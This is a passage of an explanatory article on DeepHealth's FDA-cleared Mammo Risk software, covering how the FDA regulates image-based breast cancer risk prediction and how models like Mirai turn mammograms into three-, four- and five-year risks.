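# DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, an FDA-cleared AI that predicts breast cancer risk from 3D mammograms

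## What the FDA cleared and what the software is for

Mammo Risk is software that uses a woman's mammogram to estimate her risk of developing breast cancer. Its maker, DeepHealth, is a subsidiary of the US imaging company RadNet. On 24 November 2026, DeepHealth announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the product. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026), which carried the announcement, the software estimates the risk within three, four and five years. It works on 3D mammograms, including 3D and 2D images combined, from several manufacturers' machines. It uses images that a clinic has already taken, so the woman needs no extra scan.

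The FDA cleared Mammo Risk through its 510(k) process, in which a company shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Clearance is different from the approval the agency requires for the riskiest devices, and usually less demanding.

The clearance was announced on 24 November, but the FDA may have granted it somewhat earlier, because a company may publicise a decision some time after receiving it. Neither Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, nor Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Breast Cancer Risk Tool*, gives the date of the decision.

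DeepHealth calls Mammo Risk the first FDA-cleared image-based risk software for 3D mammography. Hall repeats this with the word "reportedly", which seems appropriately cautious. DeepHealth can claim only the use of 3D images as new, because the FDA had already authorised an image-based risk product, Clairity Breast, in May 2025. Whether a product uses 3D images can also depend on the definition. AuntMinnie's *Lunit submits 510(k) to U.S. FDA for breast cancer risk prediction model* reports that the company Lunit has submitted a five-year risk model that accepts either digital or synthetic images, and a synthetic image is a flat picture that a computer makes from a 3D mammogram.

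### 2D and 3D mammograms

To take a 2D mammogram, a technologist compresses the breast between two plates and passes X-rays through it onto a digital detector. A routine exam includes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. Each view flattens the full thickness of the breast into one picture, so normal tissue above or below a tumour can hide it, and overlapping strands of normal tissue can look like a lump.

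A 3D mammogram, or digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT), starts with the same breast compression as a 2D mammogram. The X-ray tube then moves through an arc and takes a series of low-dose exposures from different angles. Structures at different depths shift relative to one another between exposures, and a computer uses those shifts to build a stack of thin image slices through the breast. A radiologist can scroll through the stack and view each layer with much less interference from the tissue above and below. Because the tube covers only a limited arc, the slices are sharp across the breast but blurred in depth, which makes DBT less fully three-dimensional than a CT scan.

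Radiologists still want a 2D image too, partly to compare with earlier mammograms. A clinic can take a separate 2D exposure during the same visit or compute a synthetic 2D image from the 3D data, which avoids a second dose of radiation. DeepHealth's phrase "combined 3D/2D imaging workflows" could cover either.

It is unclear whether Mammo Risk can also work on a 2D mammogram alone. Hall writes that its predictions rest on DBT "as well as digital mammography", which suggests that it can, but the announcement's wording is narrower. DeepHealth's product page, *Breast Solutions*, does not resolve this. A footnote to the company's detection and density tools restricts their use of 2D images to Europe. Another footnote repeats the restriction and adds "FDA Pending", but it is unclear which product this refers to, and it could be Mammo Risk. The question matters less than it would have ten years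 ago, since more than 90% of US mammography facilities now have 3D equipment. DeepHealth uses that figure to argue for the product's importance, but it is the share of facilities that offer 3D mammography, not the share of women who receive it.

Both kinds of mammogram show breast density, which is the share of the breast made up of fibrous and glandular tissue. This tissue absorbs more X-rays than fat does, so it looks white while fat looks dark. Tumours also look white, so dense tissue can hide them. Apart from hiding tumours, dense tissue is associated with a higher chance of developing breast cancer.

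Breast density alone is a crude predictor of breast cancer risk. *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that applied an image-based risk model (not Mammo Risk) to more than 245,000 screening mammograms from five US sites and one European site. Women the model classed as high-risk had over four times the cancer incidence of those it classed as average-risk, while grouping women by density showed only a modest difference. Such models measure density and, according to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools Comparative Tables*, also tissue complexity and subtle patterns that human readers cannot see.

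### Finding a cancer and estimating a risk

Suppose a 54-year-old woman named Ruth goes for her routine mammogram. The radiologist looks for signs of a tumour, such as a mass, a distortion or a cluster of tiny calcium deposits, and finds none. Ruth gets a letter saying her result is normal and inviting her back for her next screening.

Detection software would help the radiologist with that task. DeepHealth sells such a product, Mammo Dx, which marks suspicious regions on the images and grades how suspicious they are. It would ideally mark nothing on Ruth's mammogram.

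Mammo Risk instead uses the same images to estimate how likely Ruth, who has no visible cancer today, is to be diagnosed with breast cancer in the coming years. Suppose a risk model put her chance at 1.4% within three years, 2.0% within four and 2.6% within five (these numbers are invented). The figures are cumulative, so the five-year risk includes the three-year risk. A five-year risk of 2.6% means that about 26 out of 1,000 women with the same estimate are expected to be diagnosed within five years.

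Nobody can check Ruth's 2.6% estimate from her outcome alone, because neither staying healthy nor developing cancer in the fourth year would prove it wrong. A doctor can test a suspicious spot with a biopsy within weeks, but testing a risk estimate takes thousands of women and years of follow-up. A later cancer would not show that the radiologist made a mistake, since the tumour may not have existed on the day of the mammogram. In practice, finding an existing cancer and predicting a future one are not fully separate, because a small tumour may already be present and go unseen.

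Clinics also need to handle the two tasks differently. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* reports that Clairity Breast analyses the mammogram separately from the radiologist's reading and produces a five-year risk percentage that the clinic can pass on to the patient. Mammo Risk has a similar purpose, which DeepHealth describes as identifying women who show no apparent sign of cancer but may have an elevated risk. Ruth's doctor could then consider supplemental screening, such as an MRI or ultrasound in addition to the routine mammogram.

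In its announcement, DeepHealth supports this purpose with survival figures. Five-year relative survival is close to 100% when doctors diagnose breast cancer early, and 34% once it has spread to distant parts of the body. These figures are a reason to want earlier diagnosis, but they aren't evidence that a risk score leads to it. Yesil, a physician who writes about medical AI, likewise says that a high score matters only if it changes what doctors do.

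### What questionnaires ask, and whom they miss

Doctors usually estimate breast cancer risk with questionnaire-based models, of which the best known are Gail and Tyrer-Cuzick. The Gail model uses a woman's age, her age at her first period and at the birth of her first child, how many of her close relatives (mother, sisters, daughters) have had breast cancer, whether she has had breast biopsies, and her race or ethnicity. Tyrer-Cuzick uses a much fuller family history, with more distant relatives and their ages at diagnosis, and adds factors such as height, weight, menopause and hormone therapy. Newer versions of Tyrer-Cuzick can also include breast density.

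In outline, the Gail model takes the rate at which women of a given age develop breast cancer and multiplies it by a factor for each answer that raises the risk. It then adds up the result over the coming years, allowing for the chance that the woman dies of something else first. For illustration, if 54-year-old women with no risk factors had a five-year risk of 1.3%, and having a mother with breast cancer multiplied the risk by 1.8, a 54-year-old whose mother had breast cancer would have an estimated risk of about 2.3%. Ruth has no affected relatives and has never had a biopsy, so her estimate stays close to the starting figure.

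This is a problem because, like Ruth, most women who develop breast cancer have no known genetic mutation and report no family history, according to RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time*. Femtech Insider, a trade site, puts the share without a family history at 85% and adds that nearly half of women diagnosed have no identifiable risk factor. It cites no study for either number, so both are best taken as rough estimates. Whatever the exact share, a family history can greatly raise one woman's risk and still account for a minority of cancers, because most women do not have one. A formula with little except age to work with gives nearly all 54-year-old women the same risk estimate.

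The older models also rely on family history, and women may not know or may misremember their relatives' illnesses. Yesil argues that doctors miss high-risk patients because of such gaps. Researchers built the older models mainly on data from white women of European descent, and Femtech Insider reports that the models have not worked as well for other groups.

An image-based risk model doesn't rely on patients' memories, but it can still do worse in a population other than the one it was trained on. Constance Lehman, who led the research behind the criticism of questionnaires in RSNA's account of changing risk scores, is a professor of radiology at Harvard and also the chief executive of Clairity, which sells an alternative. DenseBreast-info rates AI risk prediction as only "slightly more accurate than standard risk models".

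### DeepHealth, RadNet and iCAD

RadNet runs outpatient imaging centres, where people go for mammograms, MRI and other scans. In July 2025 it had 401 centres in eight states, including California, New York and Texas (Axente, 2025, *RadNet's Wholly-Owned Subsidiary, DeepHealth, Completes Acquisition of iCAD*). RadNet groups its software businesses, many of which it bought, under the DeepHealth brand. It therefore owns a company that sells imaging software and could be a large user of that software itself. It also sells the kind of scan that a high risk score might prompt. These interests are a reason to want test results from people outside the company, though they are not evidence against the product.

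On 17 July 2025 RadNet completed its acquisition of iCAD, a US maker of breast imaging software. iCAD's ProFound AI Risk estimated a woman's breast cancer risk over one or two years from a 2D or 3D mammogram. It had the CE mark needed for sale in Europe and a Canadian licence, but it had no FDA clearance, and US clinics could use it only for research.

In December 2025 DeepHealth launched the Breast Suite, a package of mammography software that it said drew partly on iCAD's technology. Its risk tool again predicted risk over one to two years and was available in Europe but not cleared in the United States, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Introduces Breast Suite* (2025). The FDA cleared Mammo Risk less than a year later.

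Mammo Risk may be a renamed version of iCAD's ProFound AI Risk, but this is unconfirmed. DeepHealth did rename a related product, ProFound Pro, as Mammo Dx, but neither its product page nor Hall's and Yesil's reports of the clearance connect Mammo Risk with iCAD's tool. ProFound AI Risk estimates risk over one or two years, and it would need at least a new calculation, and perhaps new training, to give Mammo Risk's figures for three, four and five years. DeepHealth promoted the earlier tool with results from a study of 154,000 women in Europe, but those results concern short-term risk and don't replace a test of Mammo Risk.

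ProFound AI Risk, an older product that DeepHealth's parent company owned, already estimated breast cancer risk from 3D mammograms. That casts doubt on the claim by Niccolò Stefani, who leads DeepHealth's clinical AI business, that Mammo Risk is the "world's first and only" image-based risk software for 3D mammography. The claim that it was the first with FDA clearance is easier to defend.

### What is public about Mammo Risk

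DeepHealth describes Mammo Risk in one line on its product page, saying that it identifies women at high risk of developing breast cancer in up to five years. The page also reports figures such as a 21% increase in the cancer detection rate, but these come from the company's detection products. They concern cancers that radiologists found on the current mammogram and don't show how well Mammo Risk predicts later ones.

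The only description of a test comes from Yesil, who writes that an independent study used more than 65,000 screening mammograms from 10 US sites, and that the software kept "strong predictive performance" among Black women and women with dense breasts. If that is right, the study was large and covered two groups in which prediction has been difficult, but Yesil names no publication and gives no measure of accuracy. Yesil also does not report how many of the women later developed cancer, and that number limits the precision of such a test more than the number of mammograms does.

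A doctor deciding whether to rely on Mammo Risk would want to know a good deal that Hall, Yesil and DeepHealth's product page do not provide:

- **Design.** Does the software analyse every slice of the 3D mammogram, a synthetic 2D image, or both? Does it use anything besides the images, such as the woman's age?
- **Training data.** How many women did the developers learn from, how many of them developed cancer, and did the mammograms come from RadNet's own centres?
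- **Test results.** How well do the scores rank women who later develop cancer above women who do not, and do the predicted risks match the share who do? How does the software compare with Gail or Tyrer-Cuzick on the same women?
- **Labelling.** For which ages did the FDA clear it, and does the clearance cover women with breast implants or a previous breast cancer? Which machines does it support? Does the doctor receive a percentage, a category such as "high risk", or both?

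The FDA usually publishes a summary of a device it clears through the 510(k) route. That summary is a better source than any press release for Mammo Risk's intended use, the device it was compared with, and the tests behind the FDA's decision.

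## How the FDA judges software that predicts breast cancer risk

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes simple items such as tongue depressors, and class III includes devices such as pacemakers, which usually need full approval. Most software that analyses medical images is in class II and reaches the market through the 510(k) process, which compares the new product with an older one, called the predicate.

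A new kind of device has no predicate, so US law puts it in class III by default, even when its risks are modest. The company can ask for a lower class through the De Novo process. The FDA agrees if it can write rules that give reasonable assurance that this type of device is safe and effective.

### How Allix5 opened the route

Clairity needed De Novo for Clairity Breast, called Allix5 in FDA filings, because no product on the US market did the same job. The FDA received the request on 6 September 2024 and granted it on 30 May 2025 (FDA, 2025). The review took almost nine months, although the law allows 120 days.

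In the same order, the FDA created a new class II device type, the "radiological software device to predict future breast cancer risk" (21 CFR 892.8500). It covers software that analyses breast images, or data derived from them, and gives a health professional a probability, a risk category or both. The definition does not specify 2D or 3D images, or how many years ahead the software must predict. A product that reads 3D mammograms and gives three-, four- and five-year risks can therefore belong to the same type as Allix5, which reads 2D mammograms and gives only a five-year risk.

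The FDA can exempt some class II devices from the 510(k) process, but it chose not to exempt this type. Every later product of this type therefore needs its own clearance before it goes on sale. Those products can use Allix5 as their predicate, since a device the FDA has authorised through De Novo may serve as one (Pharmacy Times, 2025).

### What "substantially equivalent" requires

To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Having the same technology as well is usually enough. If the technology differs, the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question.

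If DeepHealth used Allix5 as the predicate for Mammo Risk, the intended use would match, because both products estimate the future risk of breast cancer in women not known to have it. Mammo Risk's 3D images would be a difference in technology, so DeepHealth would need data showing that the predictions were still reliable. Software that told doctors which preventive drug to prescribe could not use Allix5 as its predicate, because its intended use would be different.

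Companies often compare a new device with its predicate by showing that it is not inferior, which means it can be slightly worse as long as the gap stays within a margin set beforehand. ScreenPoint Medical, a Dutch company, ran a version of its cancer detection software on 10,690 past exams to show this, according to *Transpara 1.7.2*, a page from Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records.

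Clearance also covers only the uses the company has stated. When the FDA cleared iCAD's detection software in November 2024, it limited its finding of equivalence to the uses listed in an enclosure to the clearance letter, which Innolitics reproduces. Clearance for detecting tumours does not permit a company to market the same software for predicting risk.

### Why clearance does not show that a device saves lives

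A risk score can save a woman's life only if it is roughly right, her doctor changes her care because of it, and that change prevents a cancer or finds it early enough to matter. The FDA's review of Clairity's Allix5 covered only the accuracy of the score. Clairity ran the software on old mammograms and checked which women had later developed cancer, according to the FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *Allix5*. No woman in the study received different care because of her score, so the study could not show whether using the software reduces deaths.

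When the FDA weighed the benefits of Allix5 against its risks, the benefits it listed all concerned prediction. It found that Allix5 was acceptably accurate in the screening population and among women with dense breasts, and that it avoided errors caused by patients misreporting their history. Allix5 has not been shown to affect survival, so showing that a later product is equivalent to it cannot show that the later product affects survival.

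A reasonable argument for this standard is that doctors already use the Gail and Tyrer-Cuzick questionnaires to decide who needs extra screening, and nobody requires a trial showing that those questionnaires save lives. If the FDA required such a trial for software, women might wait a decade or more for a tool that ranks risk better than the questionnaires do. The FDA based its minimum for Allix5's ranking ability on published results for older models. However, Clairity did not run those models on the same women, so its study did not directly compare them with Allix5.

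### The harms the FDA wanted to prevent

Class II devices often have to meet special controls, which are rules written for one type of device. In its order, the FDA listed the harms that risk prediction software could cause and the measures the agency wanted against each.

| What could go wrong | Possible harm | Required measures |
|---|---|---|
| The score is too high (false alarm) | Unnecessary scans or preventive treatment | Clinical testing, software checks, labelling, monitoring after sale |
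| The score is too low (false reassurance) | No extra scans or preventive treatment for a woman who needs them | Clinical testing, software checks, labelling, monitoring after sale |
| The score varies with the machine, its settings or the choice of image | Either of the errors above | Clinical testing, software checks, labelling, monitoring after sale |
| The doctor misunderstands the score or relies on it too much | The wrong risk category and poor decisions about care | Labelling, monitoring after sale |
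| The patient thinks a low risk means no risk | Missed routine screening or prevention | Labelling, monitoring after sale |

**Clinical testing** is the main protection against false alarms and false reassurance. A company must set its goals before it sees the results, so it cannot pick a flattering measure afterwards. It must also test the software on data not used in training, because a model can learn quirks of the clinics that supplied its training images and perform better on their mammograms than on others. Clairity trained Allix5 on mammograms from 22 sites and tested it on those from five others. The test data must also resemble the patients and image quality expected in ordinary use.

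The FDA requires evidence of both discrimination (how well the software ranks women by risk) and calibration (how closely its predicted percentages match actual cancer rates). Calibration matters because a fault that doubled every woman's score would leave the ranking unchanged but raise Ruth's five-year estimate from 2.6% to 5.2%. Her doctor might then order scans she did not need. A company must report both measures separately for each test site, demographic group and type of mammography machine, because a good average can hide poor predictions for some women.

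The FDA sometimes authorises a device without enough evidence that it works for one group. Clairity's test included 1,738 exams from women with breast implants, but cancer followed only 21 of them, too few to show that the software worked for these women. The FDA authorised Allix5 with a warning about implants. It also required a caution about scores above 5%, because the software tended to overestimate risk at the top of its range.

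The FDA reasoned that overestimating a high risk would probably not change a woman's care, because guidelines typically recommend extra screening or prevention once five-year risk passes a much lower threshold, such as 1.7% or 3%. For example, a woman with a true risk of 6% would probably get the same advice if she scored 9%. This is a fair argument about who should be offered an extra scan, but an inflated score can still cause unnecessary anxiety, which the FDA itself counted among the harms of overestimation.

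**Reproducibility testing** checks how much a score depends on the way the technologist took the picture. Clairity altered each of 102 exams in ten ways that imitated differences between visits, such as changes in position and brightness, rather than X-raying women repeatedly. According to the decision summary that Innolitics reproduces, nearly all the variation in scores came from differences between the exams, not from the alterations. Even so, the scores for a single exam typically varied by 17.5% of their average. For a woman with an average score of 2.6%, that is about half a percentage point in either direction, which could put her above or below a 3% threshold.

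In a separate test, Clairity replaced one image in an exam with another valid image of the same view. The score changed by 0.43 percentage points on average, and the agreement between scores met the limit the company had set. These figures matter to doctors when a score falls just to one side of a cut-off, because a different image could have put it on the other side.

As part of the **software checks**, the company must show that the program can determine whether an image is good enough to use. It must also give the FDA a technical description of the model and its inputs and outputs.

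The **label** must tell doctors to consider other clinical information as well as the score. A woman with a harmful BRCA1 mutation, for example, has a high risk of breast cancer whatever her mammogram looks like. If her doctor relied only on a low image-based score, she could lose access to the MRI screening she needs. The label must also list the groups for whom the software may work poorly and summarise the test results.

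Labelling is probably the weakest of these protections, because it works only if people read it and act on it. The special controls do not require a company to test how doctors use the scores or whether patients understand them. Clairity's submission contained no specific information on patients' views. A woman who sees "1.1%" in her online record may never see the manual that explains why she should still have her next mammogram.

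**Monitoring after sale** is meant to catch problems that the original study missed or that appear later. A manufacturer must have a plan for checking how its software performs in real clinics, finding the cause of any change and telling users about it. Clairity's plan includes tracking changes to the mammography machines and shifts in each clinic's statistics. If a machine upgrade raised the average score at one clinic, the company could notice within weeks, but fully confirming that the five-year predictions were right would still take five years.

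### Why the score may not guide the reading of the scan

Allix5's output is for use after the radiologist has finished interpreting the mammogram. The software receives the images from the clinic's archive and sends its percentage to the patient's record, where a doctor can view it alongside the patient's history. The FDA requires all devices of this type to carry a warning that the output is not for guiding the interpretation of imaging exams.

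If Ruth's radiologist saw the score before reading her mammogram, a very low score might lead the radiologist to dismiss a faint distortion that is a real tumour. A high score might lead the radiologist to call Ruth back for a harmless shadow. The score doesn't help tell a tumour from a shadow, because it is a single number for the woman and does not point to a place in the breast. Clairity's study did not test whether radiologists read mammograms better or worse when they can see the score.

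The FDA classifies detection software as a different device type, and companies have to test it for detection. If risk software could also influence the reading of the mammogram, a company could sell what was in effect a detection aid without showing that it helped with detection.

The separation is harder to maintain over time. When Ruth comes back for her next mammogram, last year's score may be in her record, and the radiologist may well see it before looking at the new images.

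### Which images each product can use

Allix5 needs the four standard 2D views and accepts them from only two machines, the Lorad Selenia and the Selenia Dimensions, both made by the US company Hologic. The FDA's authorisation covers only 2D images that the machine takes directly, not synthetic ones.

A clinic that has moved to 3D and relies on synthetic images could not use Allix5, as authorised in May 2025, without going back to a separate 2D exposure. A clinic with another manufacturer's machines could not use it at all.

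Mammo Risk would avoid both problems if it works as announced. The announcement carried by Imaging Technology News describes compatibility only with "supported systems", so a clinic would need to check that its own machine is supported. Wider compatibility is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the predictions are better. It also gives DeepHealth more to prove, because the special controls require results for each image acquisition system.

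### What is known about Mammo Risk's FDA filing

Hall reports the clearance without giving a 510(k) number, a predicate device or the full indications for use. By early December 2026, none of these had turned up elsewhere, and neither had the FDA's summary of its decision. These gaps are not a reason to doubt the clearance. In its public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA explains that it adds some authorised devices in a later update because their decision summaries were not published in time.

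Allix5 is probably the predicate. DeepHealth would have needed one with the same intended use, and in June 2026 Innolitics' *Radiological Software Device To Predict Future Breast Cancer Risk* listed no other product under Allix5's device type. But the FDA could have cleared another suitable product between June and November, and a company can name more than one predicate.

Mammo Risk's public FDA record, when it becomes available, should show whether DeepHealth had to meet the same special controls as Clairity. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for a newer version of ScreenPoint's detection software includes a three-letter code for the device type. The code for risk prediction software is SEZ. If Mammo Risk's record has that code, the same controls applied.

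In that case, the FDA has already seen evidence on Mammo Risk's discrimination and calibration, including results for different groups of women. DeepHealth would have to summarise those results in the product's labelling, so a clinic considering the software could ask for the user manual without waiting for a journal article.

### Where competing products stand

Clairity Breast is already in use. In February, almost nine months after the FDA's decision, Imaging Technology News (2026) reported that the first clinical patient had received a score. Clairity's partner was Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

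The Korean company Lunit is seeking to enter the US market with INSIGHT Risk, a model that predicts five-year breast cancer risk and that Axis Imaging News traces to Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis. Lunit announced its 510(k) submission on 8 December 2025 and expected that clearance could come in 2026, according to *Lunit Submits 510(k) Application for Image-Based Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model* (Lee, 2025). No report of a clearance had appeared by early December 2026.

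That is a long wait for Lunit. The database page *Lunit, Inc* lists six Lunit devices that the FDA had cleared by the end of April 2026, after reviews of 30 to 169 days, but does not list INSIGHT Risk. It is unclear whether the FDA is still reviewing the application, has asked for more data or has reached a decision that Lunit has not announced.

The technology behind INSIGHT Risk has the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, according to WashU's *AI-based breast cancer risk technology receives FDA Breakthrough Device designation*. The designation offers promising devices a faster path through review. It does not allow the company to sell the product, which can still fail the review.

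DeepHealth's claim to be first looks correct unless the FDA cleared Lunit's INSIGHT Risk earlier. INSIGHT Risk accepts synthetic images, so it could work in clinics that take only 3D mammograms.

On 29 November 2026, five days after DeepHealth's announcement, ScreenPoint Medical presented a competing risk product, TRI5, in *ScreenPoint Expands Breast AI Ecosystem with TRI5 Risk Assessment and MammoCloud* (2026). It is unclear whether the FDA has cleared TRI5. ScreenPoint's August 2026 clearance was for detection software, which belongs to a different device type.

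## How a mammogram is turned into a three-, four- and five-year risk

DeepHealth has not published the design of Mammo Risk. Research groups have described in detail how similar models turn a mammogram into a probability, but Mammo Risk may differ from these models at any step.

The best documented model is Mirai. Yala, Mikhael and colleagues built it from mammograms taken at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and described it in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (2021). Constance Lehman, a founder of Clairity, was one of the paper's two senior authors. Mirai is old by AI standards and works only on 2D mammograms, but newer models still reuse parts of it.

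### Preparing the images

Mirai needs all four standard views, two of each breast, so a woman who has had one breast removed would get no result.

The program also has to convert the images to a standard size and brightness scale. Shrinking an image can make tiny calcium deposits disappear. Krasnova, Krylov and Sorokin (2026), in *Beyond AUC*, trained several recent models on images of 2,048 by 1,664 pixels. Smaller images need less computing, and *MamaDino* (2026) proposes a three-year risk model meant to match Mirai with far fewer pixels.

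### From pixels to a list of numbers

Mirai's first component, the image encoder, is a convolutional neural network. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's numbers and adds up the results. One filter might produce a large value wherever a bright thread crosses a dark background, and another wherever bright specks sit close together. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's results, so it responds to larger and more complex patterns.

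The encoder, a standard 18-layer design called ResNet-18, reduces each view to a list of a few hundred numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the encoder's filters, so the numbers have no agreed names such as "density" or "calcification". This makes the model hard to interpret.

### Combining the views

The meaning of a pattern in one view can depend on the other views. A white patch in the same place in both breasts is often how that woman's tissue is normally arranged, while a patch in only one breast is more suspicious. Mirai's second component, a type of network called a transformer, takes the four lists, each tagged with its breast and angle, and merges them into a single list for the whole exam, so Mirai predicts risk for the woman rather than for each breast.

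Mirai then uses the merged list to estimate the woman's answers to the Tyrer-Cuzick questionnaire, such as her age, weight and family history. If the clinic has her real answers, the model uses those instead. Yala and colleagues chose this design so that hospitals without questionnaire data could still use Mirai.

Yala and colleagues found that the real answers made almost no difference to Mirai's accuracy. Its AUC for five-year risk was 0.76 with or without them. An AUC is the chance that a woman who develops cancer scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

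Mirai analyses one exam at a time. *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025) criticises most risk models for making little or no use of a woman's earlier mammograms, which could show how her breasts are changing. But Krasnova and colleagues found that LMV-Net, a 2026 model that also uses the previous exam, ranked women by risk no better than Mirai did. They trained LMV-Net on a much smaller set of cancers, so the comparison doesn't settle whether earlier mammograms improve predictions.

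### From one list to a risk for each year

A developer could train a separate model for each time span, but the answers might then contradict each other. One model could give a woman a 3% risk within two years while another gave her 2% within five, which is impossible. Mirai avoids this with a final step called an additive-hazard layer, which Krasnova and colleagues write out as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

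risk within t years = sigmoid(b + h1 + h2 + … + ht)

The model computes the starting value b and the yearly amounts h1 to h5 from the merged list and the risk factors. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1. The model replaces any negative yearly amount with zero, so each total is at least as large as the one before it, and the risk cannot fall as the time span grows.

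Here is an invented example for a woman whose starting value is −4.60:

| Year | Amount added | Running total | Risk by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −4.35 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.15 | −4.20 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.20 | −4.00 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.22 | −3.53 | 2.8% |

For year three, e^4.00 is about 54.6, so the risk is 1 divided by 55.6, or 1.8%. The 0.25 added in year four multiplies her odds of cancer (the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it) by e^0.25, or about 1.28. A product that worked this way could report only the last three rows, which would match the time spans Mammo Risk covers. DeepHealth has not said whether Mammo Risk has a layer of this kind.

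*The LongiMam model* objects that such layers compute the yearly risks in parallel, without accounting for the need to reach each year free of cancer. In standard survival analysis, a yearly hazard is the chance of a diagnosis among women who are still cancer-free when the year begins. If that chance is 0.5% every year, the five-year risk is 1 − 0.995^5, or 2.48%, slightly less than the 2.5% obtained by adding the yearly chances. If the chance is 5% every year, the five-year risk is 22.6%, while addition gives 25%.

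The objection applies most directly to models that add up yearly probabilities, such as the one for 3D mammograms in *Towards Early Detection* (2025). Mirai avoids this error because it adds its yearly amounts before converting the total to a probability. Those amounts are still not hazards in the usual sense, and only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether the final percentages are right.

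The definition of "five-year risk" can also differ between products. According to the FDA's summary of Allix5, reproduced by Innolitics, Clairity's percentage does not account for the possibility that a woman dies of something else first. The Gail model does. The difference is small for a healthy 54-year-old like Ruth, but for a woman of 80, a figure like Clairity's could be noticeably higher than her actual chance of being diagnosed.

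### Training on old mammograms

Developers train a risk model on mammograms old enough for their outcomes to be known. Yala and colleagues developed Mirai using screening exams from 2009 to 2016, which they linked to pathology findings and a cancer registry. They randomly divided the women into groups for training, tuning and testing, so that no woman's images appeared in more than one group. The training group had 210,819 exams from 56,786 women, and 5,379 of those exams (about 2.6%) were followed by a cancer diagnosis within five years.

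During training, the computer predicts a risk for each exam and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model gives a woman a 2% risk, the penalty is −ln(0.98), or about 0.02, if she stays free of cancer, and −ln(0.02), or about 3.9, if she develops it. The computer then adjusts the filters and other settings slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this many times over the whole collection, without anyone specifying which parts of the image matter.

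Because cancers are rare, developers often give exams that preceded a cancer extra weight in training. Krasnova and colleagues gave these exams a quarter of the total weight in one stage of training, although they made up only about 2.5% of all exams. This weighting can help a model learn from few cancers, but it also inflates the predicted risks. Developers who want to report risks as percentages then have to correct the predictions, typically by comparing them with actual cancer rates in a separate group of women.

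Cancers missing from the training records would also tend to make the predicted risks too low. The registry behind Mirai's training data covered five hospitals in one healthcare system, so a woman diagnosed elsewhere could appear cancer-free. Clairity's training data for Allix5 had a similar weakness, since a woman could be labeled "no cancer" because there was no record of cancer.

Another problem is that mammography machines produce slightly different pictures, and a model can base its scores on the machine instead of the breast. If a hospital used its newest machine mainly for high-risk women, for example, the model might give a higher score to anyone scanned on it. Yala and colleagues tested Mirai for this by training another program to identify the machine from Mirai's predicted risks alone. The program reached an AUC of 0.76 on an early version of Mirai, so that version's scores depended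 on the machine.

To remove this dependence on the machine, Mirai's developers trained it alongside a second network, which was trained to identify the machine from Mirai's internal numbers, and they penalised Mirai whenever the second network succeeded. The AUC for identifying the machine fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. But the training data came from only two models of machine, both made by Hologic, and the team did not test whether the method worked for machines that were new to Mirai. DeepHealth says Mammo Risk works with several manufacturers' machines, so the company had to deal with a wider range of differences between them.

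### When follow-up ends early

Many women in old records were not followed for five years. Suppose a woman had a mammogram in 2014 and a clear one in 2016, and then moved to another state. Her records show that she was free of cancer for two years, but not whether she developed it in the next three.

It is better to use only the years for which her outcome is known than to leave her out or count her as cancer-free for all five years. Leaving her out wastes information, and the women who remain may differ from those who left. Counting her as cancer-free would make the model underestimate risk. Mirai has an output for each year, so her record can help train the one- and two-year predictions without any assumption about later years. Yala and colleagues excluded only women with less than one year of follow-up.

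Krasnova and colleagues use a different calculation in their own model. In their training data, 60% of the cancers diagnosed within five years were found in the first two. If the model predicts a five-year risk of 3% for the woman who moved, her two-year risk is 60% of that, or 1.8%. The penalty for her two clear years is −ln(0.982), or 0.018, which is smaller than the 0.030 for a woman with five clear years.

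These methods assume that women who drop out of the records have the same later risk as similar women who stay. That is reasonable for women who moved for work, but less so for women who left to have a lump investigated at another hospital.

The same problem arises when a company tests a finished model. In Clairity's test of Allix5, an exam counted as negative only if the woman had a clear mammogram or biopsy at least five years later. If she had neither such a result nor a cancer diagnosis, Clairity assigned her a probability of having developed cancer, estimated from the usual time between a clear exam and a diagnosis.

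### Do the yearly figures say when cancer will appear?

There is little evidence that Mirai can predict when a cancer will appear, though a woman who sees separate risks for three, four and five years may assume that such software can. Krasnova and colleagues ran Mirai on 5,011 exams from a Swedish dataset and found that it added nothing to the risk in years three and five for any exam. Each woman's three-year risk was therefore the same as her two-year risk, and her five-year risk was the same as her four-year risk.

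The training probably causes this. About 97% of exams have no cancer within five years, so most corrections push the predicted risks down. The starting value b can keep falling, but the yearly amounts cannot go below zero. Once an amount is zero for every exam, small changes to its settings no longer affect the predictions, so training cannot raise it again.

Even so, Mirai was good at separating women who developed cancer from those who did not, but much worse at predicting which cancers would be diagnosed first. Among pairs of cancers diagnosed in different years, it put them in the right order 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Predicting "year three" for every cancer would have been closer on average than Mirai's predictions, by a measure that weighted each year equally.

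The study used one dataset, which gave the timing of each cancer only to the year, so the exact figures could differ elsewhere. It also did not cover Mammo Risk, which may use a different method. But a clinic could use its own results from DeepHealth's software to check whether the three-year risk is always the same fraction of the five-year risk. If it is, the shorter time spans add no information about the individual woman, though they could still be useful for applying a medical guideline that sets its threshold at three years.

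### A model that looks ten years ahead

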